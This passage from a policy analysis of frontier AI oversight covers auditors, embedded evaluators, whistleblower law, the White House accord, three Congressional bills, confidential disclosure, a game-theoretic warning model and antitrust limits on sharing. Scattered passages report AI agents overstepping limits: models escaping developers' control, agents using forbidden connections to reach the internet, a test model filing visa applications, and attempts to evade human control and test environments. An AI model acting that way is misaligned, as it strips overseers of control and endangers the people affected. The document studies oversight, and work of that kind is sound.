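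Evaluators' financial dependence on developers is a harder problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they selected. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October, would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This condition would bar bonuses for favorable results, but evaluators could still worry that unfavorable ones would lose them the next contract.

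Pollution control offers unusually good evidence on whether auditors' independence matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was often higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories in that group then reduced their pollution.

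The researchers changed several things at once, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of how auditors were paid from the effect of the repeat measurements. The distinction matters for AI because auditors could be assigned and paid centrally now, but some of their most important judgements would still be hard for anyone else to repeat. An inspector in Gujarat could return to the same chimney with a meter, whereas Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

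The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators, which would follow at least part of the Gujarat design. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the group Fathom instead calls for competing independent verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", arguing that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Competition would probably produce better tests, but if developers choose among the verifiers, it could also produce lenient verifiers. Accountability for outcomes is also a weak restraint when the outcome is a rare catastrophe, because a careless verifier might go years without one.

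Auditors are also scarce. Khan says OpenAI's proposal assumes an industry of private assessors that would have to start from nothing. She thinks government assessment could be faster to set up and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine. She also warns that evaluations and audits could impose a cost on start-ups just as they reach the frontier, unless Congress decides where the threshold lies and who pays.

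### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding is the best of these methods for finding out what a company has left out, because an evaluator who works alongside the staff for months can follow up on something odd without asking for a document by name. METR's people at Anthropic could discover a test that an outside auditor might never know to ask about. Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law to require them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

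A law would matter because a company that invites evaluators can also remove them. It may do so when competition is fiercest, which is when outsiders most need information. Evaluators who anticipate this may avoid offending the company. They may also come to share the outlook of the staff they work alongside, a familiar problem among bank examiners. Rotating evaluators would help, but it would also lose what they had learned about the company.

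Embedded evaluators can reassure a company about its rival while revealing less than a published report would. An evaluator can read everything at Birch and tell Alder only a conclusion, such as "Birch followed its testing plan", without disclosing Birch's methods. However, Alder has to trust the evaluator's judgement, and an evaluator who has seen both companies' secrets could leak information between them.

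### Employees who speak up, and penalties for lying

An employee may know about a problem that no inspector thinks to look for. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" and that summer's incidents. They said that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

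California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or federal authorities about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's law has no whistleblower section. The draft Great American AI Act incorporated whistleblower provisions from an earlier bipartisan bill, according to Samp and colleagues.

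These whistleblower protections have gaps. An engineer who maintains computing clusters and notices agents using a forbidden connection may not count as responsible for safety, although California's general employment law gives every employee some protection for reporting violations of the law. The messages an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 might not have qualified as a sign of catastrophic danger, because nobody yet understood them. Anonymity offers little protection if only six people knew about the incident. Whistleblowers also come forward unpredictably, so Alder cannot treat their absence at Birch as evidence that Birch is careful.

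Penalties for false statements are inexpensive because they require no access, but they deter lying only if someone is likely to discover it. If the chance of discovery is one in twenty, a company that lies would pay an average of $50,000 under California's maximum fine of $1 million. At those odds, the fine would have to be more than twenty times the gain from lying to outweigh it. Better inspection also strengthens deterrence by raising the chance of discovery, so penalties work best as a supplement to the other checks. They do little about omissions. Where the law punishes only knowingly false statements, executives also have a reason not to ask their staff questions that might reveal a statement is false.

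### The White House accord

The federal government's attempt to have companies checked relies on promises. In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", and the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia (a chipmaker) and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed an accord. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord has no legal force, although *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

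The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the government's side. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, set a deadline of about 12 February 2027 for deciding how the government should handle AI. The same week, its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents or inadequate corrective action. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

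The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so a company that reports late does not break any task force rule. The administration can still put pressure on firms that want its contracts and goodwill. But a reporting system needs a definition of what to report, and settling on one can take years. Khan cites a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident under that law.

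The accord itself set no dates. At a meeting on 3 December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

| Date | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| By the end of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
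| By the end of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| By the end of January 2027 | Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect |
| By the end of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is clearly a response to the Hugging Face attack.

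The published commitments include hiring an auditor but leave open who qualifies, what the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the findings, and when the work must be finished. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with a consultancy on 30 December, a month before it needs to have any standards to audit against. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. According to ABC News, the administration had not said as of early November how it would monitor the accord.

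The deadlines may still ease race pressure. All six companies have to act by the same day, so hiring an auditor doesn't put any of them behind the others. If they name their auditors, each can see whether its rivals have kept the promise, without anyone revealing how capable their models are. Whether Alder is reassured depends on whom Birch hires. A respected evaluator with wide access would raise *p*, while an unknown firm with a two-page brief might lower it.

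### Three bills that would let officials block a model

Three bills before Congress would replace such promises with law. They would also change the purpose of disclosure, because officials could use the information to stop a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws.

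| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | Government evaluators embedded in the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before internal or external deployment | Before release | Under the system the new regulator would establish |
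| Power to block | The Commerce Secretary can block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous | No release without approval | The government can block a dangerous model |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released its text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. They had published an outline two weeks earlier. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) said the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers, and quoted Jacobs as calling it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

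Obernolte and Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, seven weeks after their first draft of a broader bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It placed developers in higher tiers based on their AI spending over the previous 36 months, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). It could therefore cover rich start-ups without revenue, which the California and New York laws miss. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, so SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

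The three differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. MONITOR's licensing system keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, so an overworked regulator delays everyone, but where officials have to step in to stop a release, an overworked regulator lets models through. FRONTIER, the least prescriptive, sets no binding federal safety standards, which would make a decision to block a release harder to predict. Under SAFE, the government sets the standards models must meet.

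Anthropic's draft bill would allow a block only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny, an evaluator who found the danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait seven more weeks before the 72 hours began. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies".

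The draft would also override some state laws. Khan warns that if Congress overrode California's law before the federal tests existed, neither would apply in the meantime. SAFE, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER avoid this by leaving stronger state laws in place.

A power to block models can change the race in a way that disclosure cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma version of Alder and Birch's situation, a company with a careful rival gets a payoff of 5 from cutting corners and 4 from taking care. Suppose the government blocks a careless company's model with probability *b*, and a blocked company gets nothing. The average payoff from cutting corners then becomes 5(1 − *b*), which is less than 4 once *b* is above 0.2. Blocking one careless developer in four could therefore be enough to make each company prefer to be careful if it expected the other to be. That would return them to the assurance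 game, where information about each other helps.

Requiring permission also gives companies more to lose from honest disclosure. A frank report of a dangerous ability may bring bad publicity under SB 53, but under a licensing law it could keep the product off the market for months while a rival sells its own. Companies would have more reason to test lightly and write cautiously, so a regulator who relied on their reports would learn less. This is a good argument for SAFE's embedded government evaluators, who would not depend on the company's account. If a regulator publicly blocked Alder's model, Birch would also learn that Alder had built something unusually powerful.

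SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capability growth, since inspectors can compare a computing budget with data centre records. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research showed the difficulty of checking capability growth.

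Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it would grow more than twentyfold over those 18 months. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but for most of that period would have to decide when to do so without the embedded evaluators meant to spot danger.

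## Public and confidential disclosure

The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would learn far more than any company publishes, and officials would have to decide who else should know. Suppose evaluators find that Alder's new model can break into a widely used operating system. The firm that maintains the system needs the details of each flaw to repair it, but a criminal could use the same details to attack. Even without the details, Alder's rival Birch could conclude from the finding that Alder's model is very good.

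### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | What it can do with the information | Harm if the information reaches it or leaks from it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Compare a company's promises with its conduct, choose other products or employers, press for new laws | Attackers and rivals get everything at the same moment |
| Government | Warn other agencies, strengthen defences, investigate, and sometimes block a model | A leak informs rivals, while the public still cannot check what officials did |
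| Auditors | Test the company's claims against its records | One client's secrets may reach another |
| Rival companies | Fix the same weakness in their own models, match a competitor's precautions | They can use it to catch up, even without a leak |

Alder can give each recipient a different part of the finding. The maintainers get details of the flaws, officials learn what the model can do and when Alder plans to release it, and an auditor sees the test records. Birch may need only a warning that models at this level can escape a common type of test environment. The public can learn the rest after the maintainers fix the flaws.

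Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If 50 organisations each have an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 39 per cent. The harm from a leak depends on when it happens. Details of a software flaw are mostly harmless once users install the fix, and news that a developer is ahead loses most of its value when the developer releases its model. A good training method may help rivals for much longer. It would therefore make more sense to set a date when confidentiality ends for each kind of secret than to keep a whole report confidential forever.

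### A warning that a rival also reads

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models what happens when one warning reaches both defenders and a competitor. Alder, a developer, tests an AI model during development. If it finds verifiable evidence of a danger, it can publish a warning or stay silent, but it cannot fake a warning. Defenders who read the warning take precautions, such as repairing software. Birch, the competitor, then chooses whether to keep to its planned schedule or bring forward its next big investment, which is called pursuit.

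The warning tells Birch about Alder's progress only indirectly, because advanced projects discover dangers more often than others do. Alder counts as advanced if it has reached a technical milestone that still leaves Birch a chance to catch up. The values below are illustrative.

| Variable | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Probability that Alder is advanced, given that it has found a danger | 0.6 |
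| *u* | Probability of Alder being advanced above which Birch gains by speeding up | 0.4 |
| *K* | Alder's loss if Birch speeds up | 2 if Alder is advanced, 1 if not |
| *k* | Alder's cost of preparing a warning, which only Alder knows | Anywhere from 0 to 5, all equally likely |
| *b* | Alder's benefit from warning, through better defences or outside rewards | 1.4, later 2.1 |
| *x* | Probability that Birch speeds up after a warning | To be calculated |

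An advanced Alder loses more from pursuit because it has a valuable lead to protect. The threshold *u* depends on what Birch would gain and lose by speeding up. Suppose Birch gains 10 from speeding up if Alder is advanced and nothing if it is not, and loses 4 either way, including the extra risk of an accident that would hurt Birch too. Birch then gains on average if the probability that Alder is advanced is above 4/10. Ding assumes that Birch would keep to its schedule if it heard nothing.

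Alder warns when the benefit exceeds its cost plus its expected loss from pursuit. If Alder is advanced, it warns when *k* is below *b* − 2*x*, which has probability (*b* − 2*x*)/5. If it is less advanced, the probability that it warns is (*b* − *x*)/5.

Take a benefit of 1.4. If Birch never reacted to warnings, Alder would warn equally often whether advanced or not. An advanced Alder would then send 60 per cent of warnings, and Birch would do better to speed up. If Birch always reacted, an advanced Alder would lose 2 to gain 1.4 and would never warn. Every warning would come from a less advanced Alder, and Birch would be wasting its money. Neither pattern can last. Birch will react to some warnings and not others only if both choices are equally good for it, which requires that exactly 40 per cent of warnings come from an advanced Alder:

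0.6(*b* − 2*x*) / [0.6(*b* − 2*x*) + 0.4(*b* − *x*)] = 0.4

The solution is *x* = *b*/2.8, so Birch speeds up after half of all warnings. A government might raise Alder's benefit to 2.1 with a subsidy.

| | Benefit 1.4 | Benefit 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous findings that an advanced Alder reports | 8% | 12% |
| Dangerous findings that a less advanced Alder reports | 18% | 27% |
| All dangerous findings reported | 12% | 18% |
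| Warnings that come from an advanced Alder | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings after which Birch speeds up | 50% | 75% |
| Dangerous findings that end in pursuit | 6% | 13.5% |

The subsidy increases the number of warnings by half, but it more than doubles pursuit. An official who read the warnings might still call the policy a success, because all of them would be true and they would come from the same mix of companies as before.

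Now suppose a law makes Alder publish every dangerous finding. Alder can no longer stay silent when it is ahead, so each published finding means a 60 per cent chance that Alder is advanced. That is above Birch's threshold of 40 per cent, so Birch speeds up every time.

Compulsory publication could still be the safer policy, because defenders would see every finding instead of 12 or 18 per cent of them. In Ding's numerical illustration, defenders' precautions lower the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. At a benefit of 1.4, each voluntary warning lowers the probability by 3 − 0.5 × 4, or 1 point, so the 120 warnings from 1,000 dangerous findings prevent about one accident. At a benefit of 2.1, the extra pursuit cancels the gain exactly. Compulsory publication would cause ten more accidents per 1,000 findings. But if precautions lowered the probability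 by 5 points, compulsory publication would prevent ten accidents, while voluntary warnings would prevent three or four. A legislator therefore needs to know how much defenders can do with a warning before deciding whether to require publication.

Ding also proves that voluntary warnings always lower accident risk if a company's only reward for warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a company will not send a warning that provokes more danger than it prevents. This guarantee no longer holds if warning also brings the company customers or a subsidy, because it may then warn even when the pursuit this provokes outweighs the benefit to defenders.

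Alder reports more of its dangerous findings when it can also warn defenders without Birch knowing. Suppose a confidential report brings a slightly smaller benefit of 1.2, because fewer defenders hear of the danger. By Ding's formulas, Alder then reports about 25 per cent of its dangerous findings through one channel or the other, up from 12 per cent, and Birch speeds up after only 10 per cent of public warnings instead of 50. A less advanced Alder always reports publicly, while an advanced one splits its reports almost evenly between the two channels. If Birch reacted to more than 10 per cent of public warnings, an advanced Alder would stop reporting publicly. The remaining public warnings would all come from a less advanced Alder, and Birch would gain nothing by reacting to them.

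Ding assumes that the confidential channel never leaks. In this example, only an advanced Alder uses it, so Birch would learn more from a leaked report than from a public warning. If a law required confidential reports of every danger, a leaked report would imply only a 60 per cent chance that Alder was advanced, though Birch would still speed up. Ding also suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold compulsory confidential logs of evaluations. The logs would show what companies had chosen not to publish.

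The model has one sender, one rival and one decision, and its numbers are not based on data from real companies. It also assumes that proof of a danger makes Birch more reluctant to hurry. That is plausible if the danger is an AI system escaping control, but less so if the system is very good at hacking, which a rival might see as a product worth copying. If Alder's lead were too large to catch, news of it would discourage Birch, as in some earlier race models.

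### The warning about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a real warning of this kind on 7 April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

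The public learned about the general danger and a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Anthropic withheld the details of the rest because more than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched. For many of these, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. Nobody can recover the document from the hash, but any change to the document would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later reveals a flaw, readers can therefore check that the company had the same description in April.

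Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within about six weeks. Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. It estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not design repairs fast enough. Publishing the details more widely at that point would have helped attackers more than defenders, because there were too few people to fix the flaws.

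Unlike in Ding's model, rivals did not have to infer that Anthropic was ahead, because Anthropic published test scores along with its warning. The scores showed a large improvement on its previous best model and the highest results of any model on a range of coding tasks. One of those rivals, Google, was also a launch partner, so it received the model as a defender while competing with Anthropic as a developer.

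OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If publicity was part of Anthropic's reward, Ding's guarantee that the warning lowered the overall risk does not apply, although fixing the flaws was beneficial whatever the motive. A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its own access programme for cybersecurity professionals, but it had begun that programme in February, and giving defenders access is different from speeding up development of the next model.

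The public record does not show that the announcement changed any rival's training or release schedule. Establishing that would require comparing what rivals did after 7 April with their earlier plans, which companies keep secret. Ding cites a clearer case of a company reacting to news of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A frontier company can evidently redirect its work quickly, but the rumours did not concern a safety warning.

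### Rules that only some companies may read

Confidentiality can also go too far. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, required officials to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

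The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that the threshold and the measuring process were classified but the framework was not. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, only participating companies would receive the details. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, noted that it was unclear whether the administration withheld the framework for national security, to avoid outside input, or for some other reason. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished.

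The administration had given a clearer reason for an earlier restriction. In June it cited national security when it told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations and send them through internal channels, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). That reason has some force for detailed results, since a report on exactly which attacks a model can carry out might help an attacker choose one. A similar argument could justify secret test questions and perhaps a secret threshold, because a developer that knew the threshold might train a model to score just below it. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, who are best placed to game the test.

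Critics from both left and right objected mainly to the secrecy of the rules. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might withhold some parts for security. They argued that the public could not otherwise hold officials accountable for deciding who gets access to powerful models, that a framework known only to the largest companies would favour them over smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework.

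The demand for published standards became more pressing after 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a security concern that it did not disclose, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. In a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published, five senators warned that developers might delay products or move resources away from frontier work if they could not predict such decisions. They asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal powers and how a company could appeal, in an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. This division is sensible because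 the public could read the rules without learning the technical details of any danger.

According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), Washington's framework reportedly covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A company's own staff may face limits on using a model during its review. If so, a company that submits its best model could lose up to a month of the model's help with research, while a rival that does not submit would keep that help. Because the framework is voluntary and its terms are private, a company may not be able to tell whether its rival has submitted a model. This gives each company a reason to skip the review and makes it hard for either to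 get credit for taking part.

The government could reduce this problem without publishing any test results by announcing, after a model's release, whether the developer had submitted it for review and for how many days. By then rivals could test the model themselves, so the announcement would mainly reveal how careful the company had been. The commitments in the September accord between Trump and the companies are public, but the final copy of the August framework that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described had no process for public incident reporting.

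### Reporting a dangerous capability in confidence

The rules for disclosure can be public even if the findings are confidential. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a system based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. A developer, outside evaluator or government tester who finds a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, ideally in government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass serious ones to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and companies that make DNA to order, so that they can act before the public hears of the danger.

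O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that discovers partway through a training run that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, who alerts the government's cybersecurity agency. The agency repeats the evaluation and finds the result alarming. The company strengthens its security, then works with officials, using the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems so that operators can repair them. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect. This outcome depends on early detection, the government having its own testers, and operators repairing the flaws in time. The slow patching of open-source software after the Mythos warning suggests that timely repair may be the hardest condition to meet.

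O'Brien and colleagues also explain that a company might not report because it may fear that the government will leak its trade secrets, damage its reputation, or punish it for what it found. If a model reveals classified nuclear information, for example, whoever prompted it could be prosecuted. Vague definitions could also produce too many reports, because a company that fears liability for not reporting will report everything and overwhelm the coordinator.

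The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June 2026, would make confidential reports compulsory. Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report certain abilities and incidents to the department, and less time if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. They would have to report abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without prompting. They would also have to report attempts by a model to evade human control, thefts of model weights, and near misses that were harmless only by luck.

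The bill would probably have covered the messages that an OpenAI team saw before the attack on Hugging Face. It exempts misbehaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke, if the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in normal use. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, but it was not trying to make them break its rules by reaching the internet. The company could still have argued that it did not understand what the messages meant, since the seven-day reporting period begins only when a developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has happened.

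The bill would exempt reports from freedom-of-information laws and preserve trade-secret protection. Courts could not admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it. No government could use the information to regulate or penalise that company, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a risk to security or public safety. Prosecutors and regulators could still pursue the underlying conduct with evidence they obtained independently. A company that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, so with these protections, a frank report would usually be safer for a company than silence.

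Confidentiality also has drawbacks. If officials learned from confidential reports that one company repeatedly lost control of its agents, they could respond to the immediate danger, but the company might challenge any lasting rule based on those reports, and the public might never find out. The department would also have to inform ten leaders of Congress, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing and within 30 days otherwise. This provides some check on officials but increases the risk of a leak. A leaked report that a model could automate AI research would be the kind of news that pushes rivals to try to catch up. The department could reduce that risk by telling Congress what the danger is and what officials are doing about it, without including measurements of how far ahead the company is.

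Other proposals would let more people report incidents. The original FRONTIER Act would let developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially, though *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that it would not stop a company from firing an employee who submitted one. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary hub inspired by American aviation's confidential safety reporting system. The hub could collect reports of minor faults that no law defines well, but a company that is far ahead might contribute least because it would have the most to lose from a leak.

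### Redacting trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In a close race, this definition can cover almost everything a rival would want to know, including a model's size, its training methods and how much it speeds up research. A company can therefore often honestly redact a figure as a trade secret even when the public has a strong interest in knowing it.

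California's SB 53 places some limits on redaction. A developer that redacts its framework or model report must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. Readers may then learn that a cybersecurity detail is missing, for example, but only someone with the full text, such as the regulator in Khan's proposal, can judge whether the company was right to remove it.

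Companies can often publish part of the sensitive information instead of removing all of it. If AI makes a company's research 1.6 times as fast, the company could publish that its research is between one and two times as fast, which tells the public that AI has not doubled its pace. Rivals would learn this too, but not the exact figure or how the company achieved it. A company could also disclose a training method only to outside evaluators and publish their conclusions about the method's safety.

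Redactions can also reveal information. If Alder publishes its research speedup when the figure is low and redacts it when it is high, Birch will soon learn that a redaction means a high figure. A law could avoid this by listing in advance which figures companies give only to officials, whatever the result. Companies could also adapt Anthropic's use of hashes. If Alder published a hash of its complete report along with the redacted version, an auditor could confirm years later that nobody had altered the hidden passages, although the hash would not show that they had been true.

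### Exchanges between rivals

Companies might learn most about common dangers by sharing test results directly with each other. O'Brien and colleagues found that the two main obstacles were fear of losing intellectual property and uncertainty about whether such exchanges would violate antitrust (competition) law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives companies a place to discuss safety, but in 2024 it was unclear how much they would use it to share evaluation results.

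American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and exchanging information can be unlawful even without an agreement on prices. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes who had told one another their recent prices on request. The exchange tended to stabilise prices in a market dominated by a few sellers, and frontier AI has even fewer. Courts generally worry more about current prices and future plans than about old or combined figures.

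A description of how an agent escaped its test environment is fairly safe to share under antitrust law, because it helps companies fix their own controls and reveals little about their future prices. Sharing release dates, prices or plans for buying computing power is much riskier. If one company told a rival that it would delay its model by three months for more tests, and the rival then delayed too, a court might ask whether they had agreed to restrict supply. This is a problem for disclosure as a response to race dynamics, because a promise to delay is one of the most effective ways to reassure a rival.

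Companies take less antitrust risk when a law requires them to publish a promise than when they arrange the same promise in private. They can also send their data to a third party that publishes only combined results. Until 2023, American officials treated such exchanges of price and cost data in health care as safe if the data were at least three months old and came from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any figure. Other industries often followed this guidance. Officials then withdrew it, partly because they thought modern data analysis made the conditions too lenient. Three months is also a long delay in AI, and a frontier industry of about five companies could barely have met the conditions.

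Congress could grant an exemption from antitrust law. A 2015 law on cybersecurity allowed companies to exchange information about threats and defences under such an exemption, but it did not cover prices or information about "future competitive planning". A similar exemption for AI would let Alder tell Birch about a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, but would not let the two companies compare training schedules, which they would need to do to slow down together. They would need a broader exemption for that, or a regulator that set the pace for both.

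## Opening research and models to competitors

Redactions and confidential filings keep competitors from learning things that would help them catch up. Two proposals from 2026 would instead require developers to share their research or their best internal models with competitors. If Alder had to share with its rival Birch, Alder would gain less by getting ahead and so have less reason to cut corners. But Birch would also end up closer behind, and in several mathematical models of AI races, close races are more dangerous.

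### How openness tightens a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argued that if developers published their code, algorithms and findings as they went along, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front. Suppose that making a very powerful AI safe takes six months of extra work, which can start only once the rest of the system is working. A developer a year ahead could do that work and keep its lead, but in a close race, a developer that stopped for six months would lose the lead to someone less careful. Bostrom made the same argument about safeguards that reduce performance, such as one that makes an AI run a hundred times slower. With more developers near the front, at least one is more likely to go ahead without safeguards.

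*Racing to the Precipice*, an earlier paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models the leader's safety level as *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Publishing algorithms reduces *D*. But Bostrom pointed out that openness may also reduce *e*, because developers who expect to share the benefits of a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the safety level is 0.5. If openness cuts the lead to 0.1 and enmity to 0.4, the safety level falls to 0.25. Enmity would have to fall to 0.2 to keep the safety level at 0.5.

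A promise to share reduces enmity only if the developer cannot withdraw it. Bostrom considered a policy of publishing freely in the early years and stopping as the danger approached, which would avoid a close finish. But rivals who expect a company to stop sharing at the decisive moment have no reason to become less hostile.

He was much more positive about sharing safety techniques, which he thought was clearly good as long as it revealed little else. Outsiders may also help more with safety than with performance, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its AI is safe than about whether it works.

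### Publishing nearly all AI research

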